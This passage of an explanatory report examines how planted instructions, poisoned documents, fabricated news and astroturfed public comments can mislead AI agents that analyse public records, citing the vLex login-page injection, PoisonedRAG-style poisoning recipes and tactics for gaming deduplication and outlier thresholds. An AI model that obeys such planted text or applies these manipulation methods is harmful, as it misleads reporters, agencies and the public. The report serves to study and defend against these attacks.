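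Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may resist planted instructions better. Reviewing is also simpler than investigating, because a reviewer reads one paper and gives a score, while an investigative agent may compare a company's filing with a court judgment and a rival's complaint. The other documents could correct the slant if the agent retrieves them and the planted instruction doesn't cause it to ignore them.

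### The fake login page in vLex's legal assistant

The damage from a planted instruction also depends on what the software does with the model's answer. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this on Vincent, vLex's AI assistant for legal research. They hid text in a document and disguised it as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's direct quotations, its answer included the planted text. The text contained the attacker's web address, and a fake vLex login page appeared over the chat window. Anything the user typed there would have gone to the attacker.

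The model only had to write some text. The fake page appeared because Vincent's interface treated the text as web code and ran it in the user's browser. If the interface had shown the answer as plain text, the user would have seen a strange quotation. Lee and Wood point out that displaying whatever the model produced increased the possible harm from a slanted summary to a stolen password.

Vincent's user had asked for quotations, and the planted text was disguised as one, so the model may have been doing what the user asked. A newsroom could have the same problem with a tool that extracts statements from court exhibits and displays them on a web page.

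vLex has fixed the flaws, according to PromptArmor's *CaseBreak*. That post also said that attackers could run code remotely, which PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* later clarified. The researchers had not found a way to run code on vLex's servers or to take data belonging to other customers. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible, but it gives no success rate, and there is no sign that anyone used it against real lawyers.

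### Many planted documents

A low success rate gives less protection when an agent reads many planted documents. If each has a probability *p* of succeeding and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* documents succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a 1% success rate and 50 planted documents, this is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

| Success rate per document | 10 documents | 50 documents | 500 documents |
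|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | Almost 100% |

These numbers count only planted documents that the model reads. An agent could go through thousands of ordinary invoices without adding to the risk.

In practice the outcomes are unlikely to be independent. If Quillmere puts the same white text in 50 bids, a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it every time. A single attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so 100 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 99% of cases. The Decoder reports that the actual figure was 63%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others, and further attempts at those did little to raise the success rate.

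If planted documents tend to succeed or fail together, it is less likely that any of them succeeds, but a success is more serious. With 50 documents that each have a 1% chance of success, the average number of successes is 0.5 whether or not they are independent. If all 50 always succeed or fail together, there is a 1% chance that all of them succeed, and the agent's whole report could be wrong in the same direction. A reporter would then have no untouched documents to reveal the problem.

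One planted document can also change how an agent responds to others in the same investigation. An agent that notices a hidden instruction may become suspicious of the rest of the file, but a request may also seem more legitimate when several documents repeat it. Neither effect has been reliably measured for investigative agents, so the 39% figure is best treated as an illustration of how small risks add up.

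### Omissions in audits

Nobody appears to have measured how often an investigative agent working on real public records leaves out a finding because a filer told it to. This is the most important gap, since the person under investigation usually wants the agent to say nothing. Gray Swan's scenarios end in a harmful action that testers can observe, but a report that omits a finding looks the same as an honest report on a company that did nothing wrong.

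Researchers could measure the effect of planted instructions without much difficulty. They could take a set of records with known problems, such as a county's road contracts after a published audit, and plant an instruction in some copies. They would then run the same agent many times on the clean and altered copies and count how often it missed each problem. The clean runs are essential because agents miss some problems even without a planted instruction. If an agent missed an overpayment in 20% of clean runs and 26% of altered ones, the instruction would have raised the miss rate by six percentage points. A study of only the altered copies would overstate that effect.

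Such a test would be more realistic if it included long filings, poor scans and several documents about the same event. It would also be more realistic if the agent chose its own searches, since a planted instruction might make it stop before it reaches the relevant page. The current rates for harmful actions are a poor guide to how often agents would obey instructions to leave information out, because an agent has an obvious reason to refuse to delete files, while omitting a company from a summary can look like ordinary editing.

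If an agent has long-term memory, a planted instruction could enter its notes during one investigation and influence another weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers published up to April 2026. Some demonstrated attacks on agents' memories, but none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up over several sessions. A regulator whose agent keeps notes on the same companies from year to year would have no published success rate for such attacks.

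## False facts planted without any instruction

An agent that ignored every planted instruction could still repeat the claims in Quillmere Paving's false completion certificate, because its job is to report what is in the records. A newsroom therefore can't use low success rates for planted instructions to estimate how often a model would accept a forged invoice.

People accept false records too, as the bogus takeover bids for Avon and Fitbit showed. An agent increases the scale of the problem because it may read thousands of filings before a person reads any of them.

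### The Epstein letter to Larry Nassar

On December 23, 2025, the US Justice Department released about 30,000 pages of files on Jeffrey Epstein. They included a handwritten letter signed "J. Epstein" and addressed to Larry Nassar, a former USA Gymnastics doctor serving a long prison sentence for sexual abuse. The letter, from August 2019, made a crude remark about "our president", then Donald Trump. It quickly made headlines, although Trump faced no accusation of wrongdoing. Within hours the department declared the letter fake.

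Axios' *Epstein letter to Larry Nassar is fake, Justice Department says* lists the department's reasons:

- The handwriting did not appear to match Epstein's.
- The postmark was from northern Virginia and dated three days after Epstein died in a New York jail.
- The return address did not name the jail correctly and left out Epstein's inmate number, which outgoing mail must carry.

The department attributed the finding to the FBI. When a local television station asked the FBI how it had reached that conclusion, a spokesperson referred the station back to the department, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Epstein files* (2025). No handwriting analysis was public by that night. The release did contain a July 2020 request for one, in which the FBI's New York office asked the FBI's laboratory whether the writer was Epstein or "another unknown person". Axios could not establish whether the department's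 conclusion came from that request.

The post office returned the letter to the jail in 2019, and prison custody records described by FOX 2 Detroit show that it arrived in the mail room. The jail flagged it to the FBI the same year, according to NOTUS's *DOJ Claims Letter From Epstein That Referenced Trump Is Fake*. None of this shows that Epstein wrote it, because anyone can put a jail's return address on an envelope, and the post office will send the letter there if it can't be delivered. The Virginia postmark is hard to explain if Epstein posted the letter from New York, so a forgery seems likely. But the Justice Department released a summary of its reasons and not the analysis, and Trump was president again by then, so outsiders had some reason to want the analysis.

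NOTUS reports that the department did not name a forger or a motive. Nothing indicates that the writer meant to deceive an AI agent, which would have been an unlikely aim in 2019.

The department added that releasing a document "does not make the allegations or claims within the document factual". This advice is hard for an agent to apply. If a reporter had asked that afternoon whether Epstein ever wrote to Nassar, an agent could have answered yes and correctly cited a page on a government website. A safer answer, true both before and after the department's announcement, would have been that the release contained a letter signed "J. Epstein".

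The department posted its correction on X, so an agent that searched only the released files would have missed it. A tool like the Epstein Files Engine, which also searches news coverage, would have had a better chance of finding it.

### Getting a false document retrieved and accepted

Researchers call it poisoning when someone plants false documents in a collection that an AI system searches. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for this to work. The system must retrieve the false text when someone asks the question the attacker is targeting, and the text must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

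Each planted text has two parts, *P* = *S* + *I*. The first part, *S*, makes the text look relevant to the search. An attacker who knows nothing about the search software can use the question itself as *S*. The second part, *I*, is a false passage of about 30 words written by GPT-4. The program tested whether a model that read only this passage would give the wrong answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 tried again, and one to three attempts were usually enough.

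For each of 100 questions, the researchers planted five texts in a collection of 2.7 million passages, and the system retrieved five passages. The results with Google's PaLM 2 show why both parts matter.

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both together | 96% | 97% |

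Success rates were between 88% and 99% across eight models and three collections. These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old and the five planted texts made up nearly all of the five passages retrieved, so the models were seldom given a genuine passage that contradicted the planted ones. An agent investigating a county contract would normally find other records as well.

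Later attacks needed fewer documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used one text per question, written as a correction. The text states the accepted answer, describes made-up events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly agree on the new answer. The method succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, but the models were small, and retrieval was easy because two of the three test collections held no more than 200 genuine passages.

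Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on forecasting questions about stocks, sports, politics and the economy. For each question, they wrote one fake news article that contained no instructions and no forecast.

To measure influence, the researchers gave the model the fake article. Of the forecasts that had contradicted it, 82% reversed on stock questions and 74% on the rest. When the researchers ran the system again without the article, 17% of the stock forecasts reversed anyway. The fake article changed 64% of decisions on stocks, while a genuine article in its place changed 22%, so the invented claim mattered more than the presence of a new document.

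To measure retrieval, the researchers added the article to an archive and let each system search it. A system that searched once found the article in 17% of runs on stock questions. The researchers also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, which run eight or ten agents in parallel with several searches each, and these found it in about 90% of runs. On political questions, the article reversed 31% of opposing forecasts in the single-search system and 63% and 74% in the two larger systems.

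A thorough search normally helps an investigation, but it also makes an agent more likely to find a planted false fact. An agent that looks at every filing on Quillmere will find the false one, while a less careful agent might happen to miss it.

### Why asking the model to check is not enough

Zhang and Stadie also showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fakes, but also 46% of the genuine passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was fake, they picked the right one 94% of the time, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But a reporter can't give an agent that hint about a court docket, because the reporter doesn't know how many of the filings are fake.

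An experiment by Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, seems at first to contradict this. They wrote misleading documents for 100 research tasks and kept only those that five models with web search had all identified as misleading. They then placed the documents among the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three models. Adding one planted document raised the share of final reports that adopted the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%.

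The results probably differ because of what the models could look up. Zhu and colleagues used claims that authoritative sources contradicted, while Zhang and Stadie invented recent events and gave the models nothing to check them against. Many public records are also hard to check against another source. For example, the only record that a contractor resurfaced a particular county road in June may be the contractor's own certificate.

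Even when agents can check a claim, they don't reliably do so. Zhu and colleagues told one of the research agents to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until something else supported it. This lowered the rate at which it adopted the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Timing had a larger effect. When the false document arrived before the research began, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that finds a false document early has more time to find something that contradicts it.

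### Fake news and a trading agent

In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (October 2026), Wang and Saxena directly compared false information with planted instructions. Their agent makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. It reads market data and news about a stock, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added short texts to the news for 15 US stocks and counted how often the decision or the number of shares changed.

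| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One false event, such as the arrest of the chief executive | 79% |
| Invented market indicators | 65% |
| Several sources that supposedly agree | 62% |
| A few selected indicators | 53% |
| A vague claim that sentiment has shifted | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| All planted instructions | 14% |

One group of instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Excluding that group raises the figure for instructions to 16%, which hardly changes the comparison. None of 150 repeat runs without added text produced a different decision, so random variation doesn't explain the results either.

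The false claim worked best when written like breaking news. In one small test on a single stock, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from a report of an executive's arrest lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%. More capable models were only partly resistant. GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators and the fake agreement between sources, which conflicted with the real market data, but still accepted the false events 93% of the time. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of the tested cases.

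The 62% figure does not apply to investigations. This trading agent was built to act quickly on news, could not look anything up, and traded without a person reviewing its answers. An investigative agent can search for a second record, and a reporter reads its findings. The study also used fixed texts and only US stocks.

The ranking seems more likely to transfer. Trading software has to treat news as evidence, and auditing software has to treat invoices the same way, but neither has to follow instructions in what it reads. A filer choosing between planting a false fact and planting an instruction would probably do better with the false fact, though criminal law covers that method more clearly.

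The studies disagree about how much the apparent source matters. Lu (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that the claimed publisher made no difference to forecasts by small models. Zhu and colleagues found that their open-source agents adopted 61% of false conclusions from prestigious institutions and 46% from obscure ones. Google's Gemini Deep Research showed a much larger gap, 54% against 8%. The wording, the task and the model all differed, so it is unclear which result would hold for public records. If official-looking sources do persuade agents, filers benefit without any extra effort, because the custodian puts their documents on a government website.

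### Hiding an overcharge with false prices

A planted fact can also be a number. Suppose that the county publishes the prices contractors charge for a tonne of asphalt, and an agent looks for overcharging. It compares each new price with twenty earlier ones, in dollars:

80, 86, 88, 90, 92, 94, 95, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 105, 106, 108, 110, 112, 114, 120

The average is $100, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the prices are spread, is $10. The agent flags any price more than three standard deviations above the average, here, above $130. Quillmere charges $150, so the agent flags it.

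Quillmere now gets five false entries of $200 into the dataset, perhaps as bids from friendly firms. The average of the 25 prices is $120. The standard deviation rises to

√(0.8 × 10² + 0.8 × 0.2 × 100²) = √1,680 ≈ 41,

where 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of real and false entries, and 100 is the gap between their averages. The new limit is 120 + 3 × 41, or about $243. The agent no longer flags Quillmere's $150, and it doesn't flag the false entries either.

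A limit based on medians is harder to move. The median is the middle price when they are sorted, so it doesn't matter how extreme the highest ones are. To measure spread, the agent finds each price's distance from the median, takes the median of those distances, and multiplies it by 1.4826. This makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the prices follow a bell curve. The agent again sets the limit at three times the spread above the median.

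| False entries at $200 | Limit using the average | Limit using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $130 | $131 |
| 1 | $175 | $132 |
| 3 | $218 | $143 |
| 5 | $243 | $149.50 |
| 6 | $252 | $152 |

One false entry defeats the first rule, although the agent would flag that entry and a reporter might ask about it. With three, the agent flags nothing. The median rule still catches Quillmere after five false entries, but only by about 50 cents, and a sixth hides the overcharge. The agent would still flag all six, and it would take 14 before the agent stopped flagging the false entries. The median rule therefore means that the manipulation needs more false entries and is easier to notice, but it doesn't prevent it.

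Medians have a similar weakness when the planted material is text. Zhang and Stadie divided an archive into eight parts, had the model make a separate forecast from each, and took the median. A single fake article could affect only one of the eight forecasts, and it reversed about 15% of opposing results. Four versions of the story, each written from a different angle, reversed 38%, about as many as when the archive was not divided.

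### One claim that looks like several sources

Reporters usually want a second source before they publish, and copies of a planted fact can appear to be one. The county engineer copies the false completion date from Quillmere's certificate into an annual report. A state grants office copies the date from that report into a spending database, and Quillmere cites the database in its next bid. An agent that finds all four records can cite three organisations for one false statement. Neither the engineer nor the grants office lied, and they may not have known that anyone would treat their copies as confirmation.

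A planter can also create the repetition deliberately. In March 2026, the team behind a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. According to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), this gave the nonexistent product a reputation.

In experiments, extra copies often add less than one might expect, because one document is already persuasive:

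- In Lu's tests on 500 forecasting questions, one false article changed 56% of forecasts from likely to unlikely or the reverse. Five articles changed 69% to 73%.
- The open-source agents that Zhu and colleagues tested adopted 54.7% of false conclusions after one document and 61% after three. A fourth and a fifth document did not raise the rate further.
- Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to repetition. Its rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

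Repeating a false claim can also make it more likely to be retrieved if the copies present it from different angles. Zhang and Stadie found that eight versions of an article written from the same angle were hardly more likely to be retrieved than one, because they competed with one another. Four articles that presented the same invented event from different angles, such as company earnings and the wider economy, raised the chance from 25% to 59%. Quillmere's claim would be easier to find if it appeared in a bid, a grant report and a safety record, since each would match different questions.

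Discussion among AI agents can also make one source look like several. Wang and Saxena had three AI analysts read the same news and discuss it before another agent decided whether to trade. The planted texts worked 74% of the time, about as often as against a single agent, because the discussion turned one false item into an apparent consensus. When the analysts instead reported separately to an agent that compared their assessments, the rate fell to 9%.

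That comparison doesn't always remove the effect. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed false negative posts about Apple to the part of a trading system that reads social media. Its forecasts became more pessimistic as the share of false posts rose from 15% to 75%. A coordinator that also received news and company accounts roughly halved the shift but never eliminated it. The experiment covered only one stock over one month.

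None of these studies measured whether the agent describes a false claim as confirmed, which may be the greatest risk for a newsroom. A reporter who reads that four records agree may not call the county to check. Requiring two sources would not help if the agent counted the certificate and the annual report as two. The agent would need evidence of where the information in each record came from.

### True figures that mislead

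Quillmere could also mislead the agent without lying. In a statement to the county, it could list the 15 roads it finished on time and omit the five it abandoned. An agent that checked every road on the list would find all 15 claims correct and might report a perfect record, even though the company finished only 75% of its roads.

No fact check catches this, because a fact check tests only the statements in a document. The agent would have to think of looking for a full list of Quillmere's contracts from another source, and then find one. The same applies when a company starts its safety statistics in the year after a fatal accident, or compares its costs only with those of expensive rivals. Much of this is ordinary advocacy, which companies can do without having AI readers in mind.

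There is little direct evidence about how agents handle selective records. The 53% figure in Wang and Saxena's study doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the texts also included an instruction to base the decision only on the chosen indicators.

In the closest other test, Zhang and Stadie took real articles and changed one fact in each. A model used as a filter removed 99.7% of wholly invented articles but only 35% of the altered ones. The altered articles were less persuasive than the invented ones, reversing 32% of opposing forecasts, but the filter did not lower that figure. Such a filter would have even less to detect in a record where every statement is true.

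Honest entries can also distort the price comparison. Asphalt laid at night after a flood might cost $200 a tonne, and five genuine invoices for such work would raise the first limit to $243, as the false ones did. If the dataset has no column for emergency work, the agent still misses Quillmere's overcharge even though every entry is accurate. Someone would have to ask whether the 25 jobs were comparable.

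## Manipulating the AI analysis of public comments

When a US agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite public comments and respond to the significant points in them. The comments go into a docket, the agency's file on the proposal, which can grow to hundreds of thousands of entries. Like the genuine invoices for emergency asphalt, comments can mislead as a group even when nothing is wrong with any one of them. Suppose a state proposes to pay road contractors only after an independent inspection. Quillmere Paving could object once in its own name, or arrange for 3,000 objections that appear to come from different residents.

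### How agencies process comments

Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Cary Coglianese, a regulation professor at the University of Pennsylvania who recalls this in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, says language-processing software now does the same job quickly and rather effectively. Chatbots have since added new uses for AI, and Erickson's April 2026 talk *AI and Public Comment*, based on 26 interviews, lists uses at almost every step.

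| Step | What happens | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Comments arrive through a portal, by email or on paper | Little use, though some portals test whether the sender is human |
| Extraction | Software reads attachments and picks out names and organisations | AI can do both |
| Deduplication | Software groups identical and nearly identical comments | Older text-matching tools can do this without a language model |
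| Sorting | Staff or software label each comment by theme, type of commenter and position | AI can assign the labels |
| Summary and search | Staff look for the points they must answer | Chatbots summarize batches, and AI search finds passages by meaning |
| Response | The agency answers the significant points | AI suggests clearer wording |

Some of the staff interviewed paste comments into a chatbot and compare its themes with their own. Others worry about accuracy, answers that change between attempts, and the time it takes to check them. One interviewee uses AI only as an index to find letters to read. That is safer than relying on a summary, but a comment missing from the index may still go unread. The interviews don't show how common each use is.

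Watchdogs and journalists analyse the same comments as agencies do. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, released all the comments from two disputes over internet regulation as a downloadable dataset. A newsroom's agent that works from such a dataset reads whatever the commenters planted, but lacks the agency staff's knowledge of who usually writes to the agency.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

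Both disputes, in 2014 and 2017, were over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic over the rest. The FCC received nearly 23 million comments in 2017. In 2021 the New York Attorney General identified at least 18 million of them as inauthentic, according to the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation* (2024). If a reporter had used an agent to count the opinions in the 2017 comments, most of those it counted would have been inauthentic.

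This happened five years before ChatGPT. The FCC's system was easy to abuse because it displayed comments immediately, accepted anonymous submissions and apparent spam, and let outside groups submit in bulk. The agency was also reluctant to use a CAPTCHA, a test to distinguish people from software. It based these choices on its own interpretation of the law, which other agencies interpreted differently.

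### CiviClick and the Los Angeles air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for over 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to discourage new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

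The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign, according to the newspaper's report, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, but he did not say who paid for the work.

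Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff asked 172 people whether they knew about the comments in their names. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments. The five are probably not a random sample, and even if they were, the true share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Staff also found an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency itself had drafted, and several messages sent from one CiviClick address under different names. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery because advocacy platforms can send messages on people's behalf with their consent.

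CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions before publication. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Klink said the campaign had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. The evidence shows that some people disowned comments in their names, but not that AI wrote the comments or that most were false.

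It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink boasted that they had made a "massive difference". But consultants have a reason to exaggerate their success. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments, by Klink's count, and a warning from a federal prosecutor that any ban or penalty on gas appliances would end up in court.

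### Speak4 and the Bay Area emails

More people disowned the emails in a smaller campaign near San Francisco, so the evidence there is better in one respect. According to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog, used a public records request to obtain 85 emails sent to the region's air regulator. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who said they had not sent the emails in their names.

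The Chronicle's article appears in Caltrain's *Correspondence as of March 13, 2026* (2026). All 85 emails followed one of five templates and came from addresses belonging to Speak4, another advocacy platform that advertises AI-written letters. Speak4 did not respond to the newspaper. The Bay Area Council, the business group behind the campaign, denied that it or Speak4 had submitted letters without permission and said that Speak4 had not used AI. According to the council, a letter could go out only after someone entered a name, email address and zip code and pressed Send. That could be true even if the people named did not send the letters, since anyone can type another person's name into a form.

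The emails asked the regulator to study the socio-economic effects of each new rule before adopting it. State law already requires these studies, and the agency has done them for at least ten years. An AI summary could correctly report that residents wanted the studies but mislead readers into thinking the agency wasn't doing them.

Somebody sent the board of Caltrain, a commuter railway, a printout of the article from the newspaper's website, including its advertisements. The railway's public correspondence now contains an advertiser's tip for keeping rodents out of car engines. Text can evidently enter a public record without its author contacting the agency.

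The Sierra Club, which supports stricter air rules, called for an investigation of both campaigns. Its *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that elected officials joined the call. An astroturf campaign is an organised effort made to look like a spontaneous public movement.

### False names, varied wording and hidden instructions

Quillmere could manipulate the analysis of comments in three ways, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

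| Method | What it distorts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False names | Who appears to hold a view, and how many | Documented on a large scale in 2017, and in smaller numbers in California |
| Many wordings of one view | How common the view looks once software has removed duplicates | Companies sell tools that could do this, but nobody has shown that either California campaign did |
| Instructions to the summarizer | What the summary includes or emphasises | Documented in court filings, but not part of the allegations against either California campaign |

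The methods can be used separately. The 85 Bay Area emails had disputed names but only five wordings, so a deduplication tool would have cut them to about five. In Britain, a service called Objector reads planning applications and writes objections for people who oppose them. Its users can give their real names and opinions and still produce many differently worded letters.

### How removing duplicates can magnify a campaign

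In November 2024, Richard Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews federal rules, gave an example of how well deduplication works. One agency's tool had reduced 300,000 comments on a proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated that docket, but someone could manipulate a docket by exploiting this kind of deduplication.

Suppose that Quillmere had planted 3,000 of the 300,000 comments, each worded differently enough for the tool to keep it. Before deduplication, the planted comments' share is

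3,000 / 300,000 = 1%.

Afterwards it is

3,000 / 30,000 = 10%.

The 297,000 genuine comments have shrunk to 27,000, so each remaining one represents 11 originals on average, while each planted comment represents only itself. The table keeps the number of genuine comments at 297,000 and varies the campaign.

| Hypothetical campaign | Share of all comments | Share of distinct comments |
|---|---|---|
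| 3,000 identical letters | 1% | Almost 0%, because one letter remains |
| 3,000 different letters | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 different letters | 3.3% | 27% |

If a model listed every theme that appeared in at least 5% of the distinct comments, Quillmere's complaint about inspection costs would make the list in the last two cases. Counting all the comments would keep it off the list in all three.

An agency can correct this by recording how many submissions each distinct comment represents and giving the model the counts. But that restores the influence of form letters, which deduplication was supposed to reduce. A language model could also group the 3,000 letters under one theme, since they all make the same point. This would help if staff then judged the theme on its merits, but not if the summary ranked themes by the number of distinct comments.

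The distortion can occur without fraud. If 3,000 real residents each sent an AI-written variation of Quillmere's letter, the percentages would be the same, and every letter would pass any identity check.

### Planting an instruction for the summarizer

Quillmere could instead attach a PDF to one comment, with white text instructing any AI reader to describe inspection costs as the public's main concern. Models differ widely in how often they follow such instructions, but a comment docket would make the attempt easier in two ways. A tool that summarizes every comment will read the planted one without having to retrieve it. And if the docket is public while comments are still open, Quillmere can download it, add its own comment and test the result on a commercial model before filing. Quillmere would still have to guess which model and prompt the agency uses.

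Splitting the docket into batches would limit the damage. If software divides 30,000 comments into 300 batches of 100, one planted instruction can directly affect only one batch summary. If Quillmere planted 300 and they fell into batches at random, they would reach about

1 − (1 − 1/300)^300 ≈ 63%

of the batches. The model might ignore many of them, but any distorted batch summary could pass its error to the final one, as happened with accidental errors in Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert's newsroom agent.

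An agency can also slant the analysis itself. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer, told a panel covered by Government Executive that officials could easily have AI ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. Screening incoming comments would not prevent this.

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher wants agencies to disclose which AI product they used, what prompts they gave it, what it produced and how staff checked the results. This might help a newsroom work out why its summary of a docket differs from the agency's. But if an agency published its prompt while comments were still open, Quillmere would not have to guess it. Publishing the prompt with the final rule would avoid that problem, but commenters could not object to the method before the decision.

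### Why themes matter when comments aren't votes

An agency has to consider the significant issues commenters raise and explain its decision, but it does not have to do what most of them want. One comment with new technical evidence can therefore outweigh 20,000 form letters. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* notes that the law generally neither requires nor allows agencies to weigh public opinion. A study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, concluded that false names were less likely to mislead agencies than one might expect, because of how staff evaluate comments.

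That is a good argument against worrying too much about totals, but it is less reassuring for an agency that relies on AI summaries. If the summary leads with inspection costs, staff may focus on those. If it omits an engineer's warning about a dangerous road surface, the agency may never answer a point the law required it to consider. Generative AI can also fill a false comment with invented data, which makes it look more like evidence than a form letter does. Brookings reports that agency staff work hard to verify what commenters tell them, though checking gets more difficult as plausible comments multiply.

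Comment counts probably matter more to local boards. The South Coast board includes elected politicians, who have reason to care how many residents are angry. The counts matter to journalists too, since an agent can easily write that "most commenters opposed the rule." Even if no comments were filed under false names, that would be a poor measure of public opinion, because commenters are not a representative sample.

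### What portal safeguards can stop

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023) argued that existing safeguards were sufficient, at least on Regulations.gov, the main federal portal. Anyone who comments through the website has to pass a CAPTCHA. Organisations that submit in bulk need a key, which allows up to 50 comments a minute and 500 an hour, and the government can cancel it if it detects abuse. The commentary conceded that a determined group could probably get around these measures and that other portals might be weaker.

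Experience partly supports this argument. By January 2024 the FCC's problems had not recurred on Regulations.gov, and both California campaigns used email, which has no such limits. The counterargument is that AI can produce comments faster than any agency can consider them. California's legislature took this view in 2026, warning that comment periods would become ineffective if agencies had to process thousands of AI-generated submissions.

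The limits seem adequate for keeping a portal running. They do much less to protect a summary. A single key could submit Quillmere's 3,000 comments in six hours, and in a 60-day comment period it could submit

500 × 24 × 60 = 720,000.

The government might well notice the larger number, but 3,000 comments would hardly stand out in a docket of 300,000. Brookings similarly says that large numbers of authentic, substantive and varied comments could overwhelm an agency without breaking the portal's terms.

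The legal deterrent is also weak, since Brookings knew of no prosecution for submitting false comments.

### Identity checks, access and anonymity

Both California agencies want better control over the comments they receive, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The Bay Area regulator plans to replace emailed comments with a website. The South Coast district, which identified suspicious emails from their language and metadata, is considering human verification for every submission.

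Verification would make it harder to use a resident's name without permission, but it would also discourage some genuine commenters. Online comments are especially useful to people who have disabilities, care for others or work shifts, and some of them may not want to hand over personal data. California's open-meeting law for local government lets people comment under an alias. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes two civil liberties groups that oppose closer checks. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could not accurately tell human comments from AI ones without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and then ignore their comment or records request.

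Planning experts suggest lighter checks, such as asking for a zip code, or verifying people privately and then letting them comment anonymously. Asking for a zip code would not stop a campaign that has a database of residents. A confirmation email would be better, but it proves only that someone controls an email address, and a campaign can create email addresses.

It would be sensible to use these checks to label comments instead of rejecting them. A Quillmere employee who saw that a road was never resurfaced might comment only anonymously, and that comment could be more useful than thousands of verified form letters. An AI summary could then report verified and unverified comments separately, and staff could still follow up on evidence from either group.

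California's SB 1159, signed on September 30, 2026, provides that an AI system is not a "person" who may comment under the state's main transparency laws. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for their own comments if they submit no more than an ordinary person would.

The new ban leaves some large gaps. If CiviClick and the Bay Area Council are telling the truth about not using AI, it would not have covered their campaigns, even if some of the names were false. It would also allow 3,000 real supporters to each send a different AI-written version of Quillmere's letter. The law lets agencies use the verification tools that a separate California statute requires AI companies to provide, but most comments are text, and the committee's analysis describes those tools as detecting AI-made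 audio, images and video.

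## Screening documents and limiting what the agent can do

An organisation that uses an investigative agent can screen records before the model reads them and restrict what the agent can do if a planted instruction gets through. Screening is good at finding hidden text, but it misses instructions in plain view, and most of its alerts will be false when few filings contain planted text. Restrictions can stop an agent from sending a reporter's notes to a stranger, but they do much less to stop it from writing an unfair report, which is probably what a filer under investigation wants.

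### The Brazilian courts' plan

The main plan for official records is *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration. The council approved it on June 9, four weeks after the Parauapebas fine. It is guidance for courts and reports no test of how well its measures work.

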